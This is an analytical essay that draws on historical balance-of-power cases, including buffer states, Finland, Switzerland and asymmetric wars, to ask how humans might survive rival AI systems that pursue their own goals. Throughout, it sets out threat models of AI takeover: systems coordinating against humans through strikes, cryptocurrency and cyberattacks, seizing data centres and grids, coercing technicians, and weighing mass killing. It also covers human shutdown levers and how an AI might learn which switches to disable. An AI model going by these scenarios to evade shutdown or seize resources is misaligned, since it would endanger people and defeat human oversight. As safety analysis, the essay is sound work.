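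AI systems also do some of the work of improving AI. Goldstein worries that this could lead to recursive self-improvement, in which each improvement speeds up the next. Scaling laws, which relate a language model's prediction error to the computing power used to train it, give one reason for doubt. They take roughly the form *E* = *kC*^(−*α*), where *E* is the error, *C* is computing power, and *k* and *α* are constants. If *α* is 0.05, ten times the computing power cuts the error by only about 11 per cent. A system would then need enormous resources for each step, and humans still control most of the chip factories and power stations that supply them. But better research methods could reduce the resources required, and a small fall in prediction error can bring a large gain in ability. Goldstein cites experiments in which models suddenly became able to do tasks they had previously failed.

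Whether a rising power becomes dominant depends less on how fast it grows than on whether others can keep up. A rival could steal or copy a leading AI system far more easily than Qin's neighbours could copy its administration, and new developers can enter the field much as Russia entered European politics. A leader that keeps its methods secret and controls most of the world's advanced chips would face less of this competition. The danger is greatest if it can also use its AI to improve faster than everyone else, because a lead of a few months would then keep growing.

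### Whether AI systems would check one another

If several AI systems reach similar levels of power, they might restrain one another as European states did, or they might combine against humans. Goldstein describes how they could organise without first having a government. AI workers might begin with joint strikes against the companies that use them, then pool money for research that benefits AI systems generally. They could vote online on common policies, hold funds in cryptocurrency, and use cyberattacks to punish those that refused to cooperate. Later they might form protection forces and eventually raise taxes. AI systems could also organise through a very large AI-run corporation, if it consistently protected their interests. Even poorly coordinated systems might be able to wage a guerrilla war inside a weak state.

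Each of these steps requires AI systems to overcome the free-riding problem that Qin's rivals failed to solve. This might be easier for AI systems than for states, because copies of one model can predict one another's choices well and may all pursue the same outcome if their goals don't depend on which copy achieves it. The agents in the Hugging Face incident cooperated, but they all came from one developer, so the incident is weak evidence of how systems from competing developers would treat each other.

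If flawed training gives AI systems goals that nobody chose, as people fear, the systems may also become rivals, because there is little reason to expect different developers' mistakes to produce the same goals. A system that wants computing power and freedom of action will find other AI systems in its way as well as people. It would also have to consider what its partners would do after a joint victory, when they no longer needed it. Humans could exploit that doubt by rewarding any AI that exposed a plot, as Qin paid officials to betray an alliance. Each system might then do better by helping humans than by trusting other AIs.

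Actors with conflicting goals can still join in attacking a weaker one. Austria, Prussia and Russia were serious rivals but agreed to divide Poland, because each preferred a share of it to a war over the whole. AI systems with very different aims might likewise agree to divide resources that humans now control, and almost all of them would gain if humans lost the ability to shut them down. So rivalry among AI systems would protect humans only if those systems could not agree on a division, or if each needed human help against the others. In the second case, humans might gain some leverage by shifting their support between rival AIs, as some small states have done between large neighbours.

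For now, it is easier to see how humans would be divided than how AI systems would be. Companies compete for customers and governments compete for military advantage, so each has a reason to keep using a risky system while hoping that others will make the sacrifices needed to restrain it. A government may also consider a rival government more dangerous than any AI. That would be the same understandable mistake made by the states that helped destroy Qi while Qin was rising.

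### Deterring a bid for dominance

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, applies the logic of balancing to states that are developing AI. It argues that a state about to build AI far more capable than humans would threaten its rivals, because it might dominate them if it kept control of the system and would endanger everyone if it lost control. Rivals therefore have a strong reason to stop such a project before it is completed. They could spy on it, sabotage it covertly or, as a last resort, bomb its data centres. The paper proposes making this threat clear enough that no state tries to achieve dominance. It calls the arrangement "mutual assured AI malfunction", by analogy with mutual assured destruction, in which nuclear powers deter attack by threatening devastating retaliation.

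This form of balancing has an advantage over the alliances against Qin because a single capable rival could disable a project, without six suspicious governments having to agree to fight together. Some states would still free-ride, since each would prefer that another carry out the attack and face retaliation. But a state that expected to be dominated within a year would have much more reason to act alone than Zhao did in 279 BC, when Qin was attacking another state.

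The proposal is weaker on detection and timing. Rivals can see large data centres, but they could miss a better training method that exists only in a few researchers' files. Sabotage may delay a project by only a few months if the target has kept copies of its work. States would also need to agree, at least tacitly, on how much progress justifies an attack. The economist Thomas Schelling argued that rivals limit wars by recognising conspicuous stopping places, such as a coastline or the first use of a nuclear weapon. AI progress offers no obvious equivalent, because capabilities improve at different rates on different tasks. A government might therefore attack a project that was years from success, or wait until sabotage could no longer stop it. Agreements to slow AI progress could make the threshold for an attack clearer, but only if they lasted.

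Even if the threat worked perfectly between states, the question of how anyone could balance against an AI system already in use would remain. Deterrence between governments depends on leaders who can abandon a project and on facilities that rivals can find. An AI pursuing its own goals might have copies in many countries, and it might not care which government suffered for its actions. States might also respond to each other's progress by giving their own AI systems more authority over weapons and research, which would strengthen the systems they might later need to restrain. A government whose air defences and banks ran on such a system would suffer serious harm if it shut the system down, and would have to trust that its rivals were shutting theirs down too.

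## States that lie between rivals

A small state between rival powers, known as a buffer state, can sometimes play them off against each other, but one of them may also decide to annex it. Siam (now Thailand) kept its independence between the British and French empires, while Russia, Prussia and Austria divided Poland among themselves. Political scientists disagree about whether this position protects a weak state or endangers it.

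### Reasons to preserve a buffer and reasons to seize it

Rivals have good reasons to leave a buffer state alone. It keeps their armies apart, so a border incident is less likely to grow into a war, and each side gets some warning of an attack. Neither wants the other to control it, so each has a reason to defend it. Efremova (2019), in *Small States in Great Power Politics*, argues that a small state in this position can sometimes ease the rivalry between its neighbours.

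Fazal agrees that the rivals have an interest in preserving the buffer but argues that they often destroy it anyway. They face a commitment problem because each fears that the other will take the buffer first and gain strength from it, and neither can credibly promise to leave it alone. A state with only one strong neighbour doesn't face such a race, because the neighbour loses little by waiting.

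A small example shows how this can happen even if neither rival wants the buffer for itself. Suppose that holding the buffer is worth 10 to each rival, seizing it costs 15, and seeing the other side hold it costs 30. Seizing it is a net loss of 5. But a rival that waits, and thinks the other will seize the buffer with probability *p*, expects to lose 30*p*. It does better to seize the buffer itself whenever

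30*p* > 15 − 10, or equivalently *p* > 1/6.

A government that is 80 per cent sure of its rival's restraint will therefore still attack. Each government also knows that the other is making the same calculation. If one learns that its rival puts the danger above one in six, it should expect the rival to attack, and so should attack first. Both sides can wait for decades while they trust each other, but a rumour or a troop movement can then start a race. Menon and Snyder, in *Buffer zones* (2017), link the scramble for Africa in the 1890s to the decline of British naval supremacy, which had allowed Britain to rule parts of the continent indirectly. Once other Europeans could take territory there, leaving it unclaimed became riskier for everyone.

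The result changes if seizing the buffer also starts a war in which the attacker loses 40. A side then loses 45 in total by seizing and at most 30 by waiting, so neither side seizes the buffer, however suspicious it is of the other. The war doesn't have to be certain, only more than 62.5 per cent likely, because at 62.5 per cent the expected loss from seizing is 5 + (0.625 × 40) = 30.

However, somebody has to be willing to fight that war. Once the buffer has fallen, the other rival has already lost 30. If it would lose another 40 by fighting, even a certain victory that gave it the buffer would only offset that second loss, by recovering the 30 and adding 10 from holding the buffer. It might well accept the loss of 30 instead, and an attacker that foresaw this would attack.

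### How much more often buffers die

The statistical evidence mostly favours Fazal, whose 2004 article put a buffer's hazard of violent death at about 2.4 times that of other states. For deaths of all kinds, including peaceful mergers, anonymous study notes on the article give a ratio of about 3.1. If an ordinary state had a 10 per cent chance of dying violently within twenty years, a buffer's chance would be about 22 per cent at the 2.4 ratio. Over a century, the chances would be about 41 per cent for the ordinary state and 72 per cent for the buffer.

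To identify buffers, Fazal took pairs of states with a long record of military disputes, drew lines between their outer borders, and counted any state inside that zone as a buffer, unless an ocean separated the rivals. According to the notes, the main results held when Fazal treated Cold War Europe as a buffer zone, left out state deaths during the Second World War, or added the Soviet satellites. Among buffers, more powerful states were slightly less likely to die, but no less likely to die violently. Having an ally made no detectable difference.

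Buffers might also die more often because they are involved in more territorial disputes, which may be common where rivals meet. Valeriano and Van Benthuysen (2012), in *When States Die*, found that involvement in such a dispute reliably predicts state death. Lemke tested both ideas in *Political Geography and the Survival of States* (2025), another chapter of *How States Die*, and reports strong evidence that being a buffer is dangerous but none that territorial disputes explain the danger. Buffers were also more likely to lose their wars, which accounts for part of their higher death rate. Lemke's unusually broad definition of state death makes the two studies hard to compare, but it is reassuring that such different lists of state deaths lead to similar conclusions.

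Neither result settles whether a second strong power helps a weak state that already has one beside it. That would require comparing states between two powers with states beside only one. Fazal's comparison group also contains states with no dangerous neighbour, so some of the extra risk may come simply from being near strong and quarrelsome powers.

Some evidence suggests that rivalry can also help weaker actors survive. *International influences on the survival of territorial nonstate actors* examines unrecognised governments in the developing world and finds that the state claiming their territory is less likely to reabsorb them if it has rivals abroad. This is compatible with Fazal's finding. A foreign rival may gain from keeping a breakaway region alive without wanting to own it, whereas the powers on either side of a buffer often have a use for its land.

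### Five buffers

In 1772 Poland was one of the largest states in Europe, but a single member of its parliament could block legislation, and Russia already controlled much of its politics. Russia had little reason to share that control, but it was winning a war against the Ottoman Empire, which alarmed Austria. Frederick II of Prussia wanted to settle their quarrel by giving all three powers some Polish land. The fear of war between its neighbours might have protected Poland, but it gave them a reason to divide the country, and Poland lost almost a third of its territory.

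Poland then tried to strengthen itself. It signed a defensive alliance with Prussia in 1790 and adopted a constitution in 1791 that abolished the single-member veto. Russia invaded in 1792 to stop Poland escaping its control. Prussia refused to help its ally and took part in a second partition the following year. Austria was left out of that partition but joined the final one in 1795. Fazal treats Poland as a classic case of rivals fearing one another's gains. That fear was real, but the partitions look more like a series of bargains than a race, and the seizure example does not allow for rivals that divide what they seize.

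Fazal writes in the 2022 essay that Paraguay "suffered a similar fate" in 1870, after losing a war to Argentina and Brazil, but Paraguay kept its own government. By many estimates, it lost more than half its population, and it had to give up large areas of land. In their 1865 treaty of alliance, the victors had promised to respect Paraguay's independence while assigning themselves much of its territory. After the war, Brazil didn't want Argentina to take Paraguay, so it made a separate peace and backed Paraguay against Argentina's claims to the Chaco, the plain west of the Paraguay River. In 1878 the American president Rutherford Hayes, acting as arbitrator, awarded the disputed part of the Chaco to Paraguay.

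Whether Paraguay died as a state depends on how occupation is coded. Brazilian troops occupied its capital until 1876, and the Correlates of War list removes Paraguay in 1870 and restores it in 1876. Since a prolonged occupation counts as a death, Fazal's 2004 article presumably records Paraguay as a buffer state that died violently and came back six years later. That coding is defensible, but Paraguay is a grim success if the question is whether rivalry can keep a beaten country in existence.

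Siam also had to give up territory. In 1893 French gunboats forced their way up the river to Bangkok, and Siam ceded its Lao lands east of the Mekong. Britain would not fight for those lands, but it cared about central Siam, where it dominated foreign trade, and it did not want a powerful France next to British Burma. In 1896 the two empires each promised not to send troops into the central river basin without the other's consent. The agreement did not protect Siam's outer provinces. France took western Cambodia in 1907, and Britain took four Malay states in 1909.

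Belgium had a broader guarantee. In 1839 Britain, France, Prussia, Austria and Russia recognised it as independent and permanently neutral. When France and Prussia went to war in 1870, Britain signed a treaty with each, promising to fight beside it if the other entered Belgium, and both armies stayed out. In 1914 the German army invaded. A threat of war deters only a state that could otherwise have peace, and Germany expected to fight France in any case. Its planners thought the best route lay through Belgium. The main drawback was British intervention, but they did not expect Britain's small army to make much difference. French generals had also wanted to be free to enter Belgium, but their government refused because it needed Britain's support. Germany occupied most of Belgium for four years, and Belgium recovered its territory because Germany lost.

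Afghanistan lay between British India and the expanding Russian Empire. Britain invaded it in 1839 and 1878, both times largely because it feared Russian influence in Kabul, which broadly fits Fazal's argument. The Afghans made the country hard to occupy, and in January 1842 they destroyed a retreating British column of about 16,000 soldiers and camp followers. After the second war, Britain withdrew its troops, paid the Afghan ruler a subsidy and kept control of Afghan foreign relations. In 1885 Russian troops seized the disputed Panjdeh oasis and nearly caused a war with Britain, but the two empires then agreed on Afghanistan's border with Russia. In 1907 Russia accepted that Afghanistan lay outside its sphere of influence, and Britain promised not to annex it.

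Afghanistan was hardly a surviving state by Fazal's definition until it regained control of its foreign policy in 1919, although most Afghans had continued to live under Afghan rulers. The Correlates of War list leaves it out until 1920, so the country that gave rise to the term "buffer state" does not count as a nineteenth-century buffer in data based on that list.

The survivors had neighbours that expected to be worse off if they took the whole country. The main obstacle to each empire in Siam was the other empire. In Afghanistan the inhabitants were at least as important an obstacle, and Belgium's neighbours faced a threat from an outside power that did not want to annex it. The rivals then agreed on limits, which made violations easier to notice and minor moves harder to mistake for major ones. By contrast, Poland's neighbours could divide it with little loss to themselves, and no outside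 power was prepared to stop them. Fazal also accepts that buffer states survive in rare cases, when something constrains their neighbours' resources or incentives. Every survivor still lost provinces, control of its foreign policy or, in Paraguay's case, a large part of its population.

### When taking the buffer weakens the taker

In *Titans that Clash and a State that Buffers*, Doğan, Karagözoğlu and colleagues (2022) work out when a rival would fight over a captured buffer state. Their model has three regions in a line. The state in the middle is passive, and the rivals at either end choose whether to attack it. If both wait, the game ends peacefully. If one captures the middle, the rivals then share a border, and each decides whether to attack the other. If they fight, the winner takes all three regions and the loser gets nothing.

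Each side in the war chooses how much effort to spend, and its chance of winning equals its share of the total effort. Let *W* be the combined value of the three regions. A unit of effort costs the capturing state *k* and its rival *c*. When both choose their best level of effort, the capturing state wins with probability *c*/(*k* + *c*). After paying for the war, the two sides expect

capturing state: [*c*/(*k* + *c*)]² × *W*

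rival: [*k*/(*k* + *c*)]² × *W*.

The buffer is safe only if two conditions hold, whichever rival captures it. The other rival must gain by attacking in response, and the capturer must then end up worse off than if it had left the buffer alone.

Suppose each region is worth 100, so *W* is 300, and effort normally costs 1 per unit. Occupying the middle stretches an army, so effort would cost a state that captured it 2 per unit. Ignoring a small fixed cost of starting a war, its rival could then expect 133 from attacking, more than the 100 it already has, so it would attack. The state that captured the buffer could expect only 33 from that war, so it leaves the buffer alone and keeps its 100. If occupation were no burden and effort still cost 1, the rival could expect only 75 from war and would keep its 100 instead. The state would then capture the buffer and hold 200.

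Doğan and colleagues show that if capturing the middle makes either side better at fighting, no equilibrium exists in which both leave it alone. The capturing state gains both territory and a stronger army, so it has no reason to hold back. The buffer's survival also depends on how much the regions are worth. In the example where occupation doubles the cost of effort, with the middle worth 100 and the two outer regions equally valuable, the buffer survives if each outer region is worth between about 14 and 400. Below that range, the rivals have so little to lose that they gamble on the middle. Above it, a state can take the buffer because its rival has too much to lose to risk a war over it.

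Doğan and colleagues also solved the model for 60,000 combinations of values, all assuming that capturing the buffer makes fighting more expensive. In 25 per cent of them, both rivals left the buffer alone. In 43 per cent, at least one rival attacked it but the two would not then have fought each other. In the other 32 per cent, its fall could lead to a war between them. These percentages depend on the values the researchers chose, so they don't show how often real buffers survive. Both kinds of attack have historical parallels. In 1922 Soviet Russia absorbed the Far Eastern Republic, a buffer against Japan, without a war between the two powers. The Ottomans conquered the Dulkadirids, who lay between them and the Mamluk Sultanate, and then conquered the sultanate itself.

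The model leaves out two things that mattered in the historical cases. It assumes that an attacker loses nothing if its attack on the buffer fails, so the buffer's ability to defend itself has no effect on whether both rivals leave it alone. Afghanistan's history suggests that this ability does matter. The model also assumes that everyone knows everyone else's costs and intentions, which removes the fear that drives the race in Fazal's account. A buffer could therefore meet all the model's conditions and still fall because one rival misjudged the other.

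### Humans in the middle

Two rival AI systems might each want the chips, electricity and legal authority that humans control. If neither system were dominant, humans would be in a position something like a buffer state's. But Afghanistan was a burden to the empires that invaded it, and a large data centre would make the AI system that seized it better at fighting. The extra computing power would help the system find weaknesses in its rival's defences. In Doğan and colleagues' model, such a gain in fighting ability is enough to rule out a peaceful outcome.

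Humans would be safer if these assets lost most of their value when taken by force. A chip factory needs a steady supply of specialised chemicals, spare parts and skilled engineers, and a power station needs maintenance. If people could withhold these things or disable the equipment, an AI system that seized a site might use more resources to keep it running than the site provided. This protection would weaken as robots took over the work, and it would be less useful against a system that needed only a few weeks of computing power, perhaps to win a contest with its rival.

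Legal authority is hard to seize because it depends on people's willingness to obey. If an AI system openly took over a court, people might not follow its rulings. It would gain more by leaving the judges and officials in office and influencing them. Two AI systems might then preserve human government and compete to control it, as foreign powers competed for influence in Poland before the partitions. Humans could end up with the status of a client state even though neither rival had attacked them.

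Secrecy would make a race more likely. Observers can usually see an army gathering near a border, but an AI system might obtain administrator access to a power grid without anyone noticing for months. Each system would then find it hard to be confident that its rival had not already begun, and in the seizure example a one-in-six chance that it had is enough to start a race. Humans could reduce the suspicion by letting each system verify who had access to important infrastructure, but they would need to do this without giving the systems that access.

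A threat of retaliation would also work only if the system making it gained by carrying it out. If one AI system took half the world's data centres, the other might prefer to take the remaining half rather than retaliate. If the two were already fighting, the prospect of war would no longer protect the people between them, as it failed to protect Belgium in 1914.

Rivalry between AI-armed states raises similar problems, mainly for third countries. Taiwan makes most of the world's most advanced chips, which both the United States and China badly want. An invader might capture the factories but lose the foreign suppliers and engineers who keep them running, and so gain less strength than the island's output suggests. Taiwan would lose some of this protection if the invader learned to run the factories alone. Automated surveillance and drones could also make it easier to hold down a hostile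 population, weakening the kind of resistance that helped drive Britain out of Afghanistan.

Humans would be most likely to survive between rival AI systems if each system could buy the computing power it needed, expected to lose access if it tried to take more, and knew that its rival would gain from helping humans cut it off.

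## When conquest costs more than it yields

Afghanistan survived partly because it was expensive to occupy, and that expense would have counted even if Britain had had no rival there. A strong power that expects to win a war may still decide that winning isn't worth it. Let *V* be the value of the prize, *p* the chance of taking it, *c* the cost of trying, and *s* what the strong power gets by leaving the weaker actor alone. It attacks when

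*pV* − *c* > *s*.

Suppose a stronger actor values a prize at 100 and peace at 60, and an attack has a 0.9 chance of taking the prize. If an attack costs 40, it yields 50 on average, so peace holds. If it costs 20, it yields 70, so peace fails. Peace holds when the cost is above 30. A weaker actor that could not raise the cost above 20 could still keep the peace by lowering the attacker's chance of success below 0.8, or by lowering the prize's value below about 89, perhaps by preparing to destroy part of it.

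The cost of conquest includes ruling the territory as well as fighting for it. The attacker acts on its own estimates of the costs and gains, so a defence that it underrates will not prevent a war, however costly that war turns out to be.

### Finland and Switzerland

In November 1939 the Soviet Union, with about 170 million people, attacked Finland, which had fewer than four million. Soviet leaders expected a quick victory and had a puppet government ready, the Finnish historian Kimmo Rentola explains in *Finland's Winter War of 1939 with Kimmo Rentola*. But the invaders had to use small roads through thick forest, and Finnish troops in the north, mostly forest workers, cut their columns into pieces. The war killed more than 120,000 Soviet soldiers, according to History Today's *'How Finland Survived Stalin' by Kimmo Rentola review*.

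The Finnish army was close to exhaustion by March 1940, and Stalin could probably have pressed on to Helsinki. Instead he made peace and took a large piece of Finnish territory. Rentola explains this mainly by British and French plans to help Finland and to bomb the Soviet oil fields around Baku. Finnish resistance damaged the Soviet Union directly, and it also lasted long enough for a much larger war to become possible.

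Finland joined Germany's attack on the Soviet Union in 1941, hoping to recover its lost land. In June 1944 the Red Army launched a general offensive to conquer the country, and the Finns stopped it. The Allies had just landed in Normandy, so Stalin was in a hurry to reach Berlin and had no more troops to send north. Taking Finland would have meant giving up whatever the same divisions could have taken in Germany, which economists call an opportunity cost.

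Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania gave in to Soviet demands without fighting and lost their independence in 1940. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Book Review* of Rentola's *How Finland Survived Stalin* contrasts their fate with Finland's and gives much of the credit for Finland's survival to its readiness to fight and its skilful diplomacy. The comparison is suggestive, but the Baltic states had already admitted Soviet garrisons, had fewer natural defences than Finland, and lay on the route between Leningrad and Germany. If they had fought, more of their people might have died without preserving their independence.

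Finland lost almost 100,000 soldiers in its wars, though only about 2,000 civilians. Afterwards it adapted its foreign policy to Moscow's wishes, even those it only guessed at, which the Australian Institute of International Affairs' reviewer calls a real limitation of its sovereignty. Finland was still in danger after the wars. By 1948 Stalin regretted not having occupied it in 1944, and Soviet officials had a coup as a fallback in case the Finns refused a treaty of friendship. Rentola includes "fool's luck" among the reasons Finland survived and doubts that its experience can be transferred to other times and places.

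After France fell in June 1940, Germany and Italy almost completely surrounded Switzerland. German staff officers drafted invasion plans that summer, but Hitler never ordered an attack, and historians disagree about why. Some credit the Swiss army, which had mobilised more than 400,000 men. Its commander, Henri Guisan, moved most of them into fortified positions in the Alps and prepared to demolish the railway tunnels through the mountains. Others credit Switzerland's usefulness to Germany. Its railways carried German coal to Italy, its factories sold Germany arms and machine tools, and its central bank bought about 1.2 billion francs' worth of gold from Germany, some of it looted from occupied countries. Still others stress that Hitler was busy, first with Britain and then with the Soviet Union.

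Neither mountains nor trade can fully explain why Switzerland was not invaded. Yugoslavia had mountains and a large army, and Germany defeated it in eleven days in 1941. The Netherlands traded heavily with Germany and was invaded anyway, because it lay on the way to other targets. The accounts of Switzerland are more compatible than the dispute suggests, because the army made conquest harder and less rewarding while trade made peace more valuable. Guisan's plan left most of the population in the lowlands with little protection, so it could not have spared the Swiss an occupation. But it could have deprived Germany of the tunnels, which were among the main things Germany wanted from Switzerland and which it could already use while the two countries were at peace.

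### How often the weaker side wins

Weaker sides won nearly 30 per cent of asymmetric wars between 1800 and 1998, according to *How the Weak Win Wars* (Arreguín-Toft, 2001). The paper measures each side's power by multiplying its population by the size of its armed forces, then halves the stronger side's total because strong states usually have commitments elsewhere. It counts a war as asymmetric if the stronger side still has at least a five-to-one advantage.

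Weaker sides also won more often over time. In a later book with the same title, Arreguín-Toft reports that they won 12 per cent of asymmetric wars in 1800–49, 21 per cent in 1850–99, 35 per cent in 1900–49 and 51 per cent in 1950–99.

The political scientist Andrew Mack suggested that strong states lose because they have less at stake. The weaker side is fighting to survive, while the stronger side's public or elites eventually tire of a war they could lose and still survive. Arreguín-Toft replies that strong states often convince themselves that a small war is vital. Britain fought two tiny Boer republics in South Africa from 1899 to 1902 because it thought control of the Cape protected the route to India, and therefore the empire. Mack's argument also doesn't explain why some asymmetric wars end quickly and others drag on until the public loses patience.

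Arreguín-Toft's own explanation is strategy. A direct strategy aims to destroy or block the enemy's armed forces, while an indirect one aims mainly at the enemy's will to fight. The weaker side's indirect strategy is guerrilla warfare, and the stronger side's is what Arreguín-Toft calls barbarism, chiefly attacks on civilians. If both sides use the same approach, nothing offsets the stronger side's advantage. If they use opposite approaches, the war lasts longer, which favours the weaker side. The data broadly fit this explanation. Stronger sides won 76 per cent of same-approach wars, while weaker sides won 63 per cent of opposite-approach wars. Opposite-approach wars lasted 4.9 years on average, against 2.7 for the rest. Weaker sides did better in opposite-approach wars than in same-approach ones even without outside support, which is encouraging for humans, who could not expect such support.

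Strategy explains much less of the trend. The share of contests in which the two sides used opposite approaches rose from about 6 per cent in the first half-century to 22 per cent in the last. At the win rates just given, that change would raise the weaker side's share of victories by only about 6 percentage points, but it rose by 39. Nationalism, cheap modern rifles, Cold War patrons and growing distaste for colonial rule probably account for more of the increase.

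The figures also measure who won wars, which is different from who survived. Arreguín-Toft counts stalemates and unfinished wars as losses for the stronger side. Some victors, such as the Algerian rebels who fought France, belonged to peoples the stronger side had conquered long before. Finland lost its wars with the Soviet Union but survived.

Difficult terrain often helps guerrillas hold out longer, but a determined attacker can clear it. Between 1830 and 1859 Russia fought the Murids, Muslim fighters in the Caucasus who raided its forts and then vanished into the beech forests of Chechnya. The Russians eventually cut down so much of the forest that they could bring up heavy artillery and destroy the Murids' mountain strongholds.

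### The threat of nuclear retaliation

Nuclear weapons allow a weaker state to inflict enormous damage even if it cannot win. In the earlier example, an attack that costs 20 yields 70, which is better for the attacker than peace. If the attack also carries a 5 per cent chance of retaliation that would cost the attacker 1,000, its expected yield falls by 50, to 20, and peace becomes the better option. French strategists relied on this reasoning during the Cold War. France could not have defeated the Soviet Union, but it could threaten damage far greater than anything the Soviet Union would gain by conquering it.

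No state has conquered a nuclear-armed one, but few states have nuclear weapons, and they include most of the world's strongest, which were unlikely to be conquered anyway. The threat of nuclear retaliation works best at deterring attacks on a state's existence. Argentina seized the Falkland Islands from nuclear-armed Britain in 1982, presumably expecting that Britain would not use nuclear weapons over the islands.

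A nuclear threat would be hard to direct at an AI system, because a strike on a data centre would kill people nearby and might miss copies held elsewhere. A nuclear war could still ruin the power grids and factories the system depended on, so the system might have reason to avoid one. That reason would weaken if the system could protect its equipment, or if it gained influence over the people and computers that control the weapons.

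### Whether conquered economies pay

Winning a war brings little profit if the territory costs more to run than it produces. *Does Conquest Pay?* (Liberman, 1996) disputes many scholars' view that modern nationalism makes this the usual result because strikes, sabotage and slow work consume the gains. It examines foreign control of industrial societies between 1910 and 1989, including German rule in both world wars, the Japanese empire and the Soviet bloc, and finds that ruthless invaders can repress opposition and compel people to collaborate.

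Occupied France's payments to Germany between 1940 and 1944 were among the largest recorded transfers from one country to another, according to *How Occupied France Financed Its Own Exploitation in World War II*. The paper uses a model of the French economy to estimate that the payments were as burdensome as a 16 per cent cut in consumption for twenty years.

Liberman also thinks modernisation may make conquest more profitable. Rich societies have more to take, and few of their people grow their own food, so an occupier can make them choose between work and hunger. Computers and cameras help resisters communicate, but they help the police more.

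Brooks (1999), in *The Globalization of Production and the Changing Benefits of Conquest*, accepts that popular resistance is not certain but doubts that Liberman's cases are typical, because they include only countries that an invader had subdued well enough to start exploiting. A population that gives up quickly in war may also be easier to rule afterwards, so Germany's success in France is weak evidence of how it would have fared in Britain. The weakest case is the only one after 1945, Soviet control of eastern Europe. A 1988 report estimated that the Soviet Union was subsidising its allies there by $17 billion a year, which shocked the Soviet premier.

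Brooks mainly argues that conquering an advanced economy would now yield less, even if nobody resisted. An invader could carry off machinery and grain but not the skills of millions of workers. Investors would be slow to fund new ideas in a country whose ruler might confiscate the profits. Companies spread production across many countries, so capturing one country might bring only part of a supply chain, and foreign partners would look for other suppliers. Money can leave even faster. When Iraqi forces searched the computers of Kuwait City's banks in 1990, the deposits had already been moved abroad electronically. Foreign investment is also a cheaper way to get what conquest would bring. By 1989, American companies owned a quarter of Canada's 500 largest corporations, and the United States did not have to govern Canada.

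Liberman has the better evidence for the period before 1945. Brooks argues more convincingly about the richest economies since then, but admits that too few advanced countries have been conquered in that time for a strong test. The argument also applies poorly to oil states, whose wealth stays in the ground whatever their people do.

In *Crude Calculations*, Coe and Markowitz (2021) try to explain why powerful countries have stopped conquering even states whose wealth is easy to extract. They focus on the conqueror's own productivity, which can both lower and raise the profits of conquest. Suppose that holding an oil state takes 100,000 people and brings in $5 billion a year. If each of them could have produced $10,000 a year at home, the occupation costs $1 billion in lost output and is profitable. If each could have produced $100,000, it costs $10 billion and loses money. But a productive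 country may also have better weapons and equipment. If these let 10,000 people do the work of 100,000, the cost falls back to $1 billion. A rich country therefore has less reason to conquer only if its productivity at home has grown faster than its efficiency at conquest.

### What AI systems need from people

People could make AI systems worse off for attacking them by withholding the electricity, repairs and chips those systems need. Cutting off electricity would work fastest, because data centres typically have enough backup generator fuel for only a day or a few days before they need deliveries. Withholding repairs would take longer to have an effect, as pumps, power supplies and chips failed over weeks and months. Closing the chip factories would do little at first, because existing chips last for years, but it would stop AI systems from replacing failed chips or adding more.

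These threats differ in how much they would hurt the people making them. Shutting down a national grid would also cut off hospitals and water pumps, so an AI system might doubt that any government would do it for long. Disconnecting a single data centre would cost its owners money and do little other harm. A threat to cut power would therefore be more believable if humans could disconnect data centres without shutting down the rest of the grid, and if the switches worked by hand.

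The supply chain for advanced chips gives humans another advantage, much like the one Brooks describes. An AI system that seized Taiwan's factories would still need lithography machines from the Netherlands and many specialised chemicals from Japan. Brooks's point about foreign investment also applies, because a system that could rent computing power would have less reason to seize it. His point about skills does not apply, because although a conqueror of Britain would need British engineers to keep inventing things, an AI system able to do its own research might need only people's buildings and machines.

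Liberman's cases suggest, however, that an AI system could keep the technicians it depended on working by threatening their families or simply paying them well. It could also watch them more closely than any occupying army could. It would then have a reason to keep those workers alive but not to leave them free. Power stations and data centres also employ only a tiny fraction of humanity, so needing their staff would give the system little reason to protect everyone else.

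Automation would reduce most of these costs, though at different speeds. Software can already do much of the monitoring and control in a power station. Robots that could replace a failed pump or cable would remove a larger obstacle. Chipmaking would probably be the last to run without people, because it depends on thousands of specialised suppliers. Companies have commercial reasons to automate all this work, so the cost of an attack could fall without any AI system planning it. In the opening example, peace would survive a fall in cost from 40 to 31, which might go unnoticed, but a further fall to 29 would end it.

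By Coe and Markowitz's reasoning, a more productive AI could have either more or less reason to attack. Chips running a cyberattack cannot design medicines or earn money at the same time, so a system that could use them profitably would give up a lot by fighting. But greater ability would also make its attacks more efficient.

Both sides could easily misjudge these costs. Goldstein argues that disagreement about who would win makes war more likely, and expects humans and AI to disagree because AI abilities are hard to measure and nobody has fought such a war before. An AI system might wrongly assume that governments would never turn off profitable data centres, much as Stalin assumed that Finland would collapse. Finland's resistance taught Stalin what losses to expect in a second war. Humans might not survive a first war well enough to benefit from such a lesson, so they would do better to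 demonstrate their control beforehand, for example by regularly shutting down large data centres in public drills. However, the drills would also show an AI system which switches it needed to disable.

### Resistance to an actor that does not need subjects

Guerrilla warfare leaves the fighters' homes and families within the enemy's reach, so it depends on the enemy showing some restraint. After British troops captured Bloemfontein in March 1900, Boer commanders were closely divided over whether to surrender. According to Arreguín-Toft, their faith in British civility tipped the balance towards fighting on. The British then put Boer civilians in concentration camps, where as many as 28,000 women and children died, more than all the soldiers killed on both sides. In Vietnam, the United States and its allies had about 53 times North Vietnam's power by Arreguín-Toft's measure. The American defence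 secretary, Robert McNamara, concluded in 1967 that forcing North Vietnam to its breaking point would have meant something close to genocide.

Restraint matters less to an attacker that wants land without the people on it. In the 1860s, soon after defeating the Murids, Russia drove hundreds of thousands of Circassians out of the western Caucasus and into the Ottoman Empire. The Circassians had resisted for decades, which gave Russia another reason to remove them. Athens likewise had no hostile population left to govern on Melos after it killed the men and enslaved the women and children.

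An AI system that needed human workers would have some of an ordinary occupier's problems, since strikes or sabotage could reduce its gains. One that needed only power stations, mines and data centres could guard those sites and ignore people elsewhere, or kill them if they interfered. It would not lose an election over civilian deaths, and its destroyed robots would leave no grieving families to demand peace. It would have no obvious equivalent of the war-weariness Mack describes, unless it still relied on human supporters or had been trained to care about the harm it was doing.

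Resistance could still do physical damage. Power lines, pipelines and data cables run for thousands of kilometres, and a few people with simple tools can damage them faster than a small force can repair them. Such sabotage can work without weakening anyone's will. It would be most useful while an AI system had few robots and widely spread equipment. A system with well-guarded sites and its own power supply would have much less to lose. If it could also release a lethal pathogen without endangering anything it needed, continued sabotage might give it a reason to kill the population rather than tolerate the damage.

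## When the weak are worth more alive than plundered

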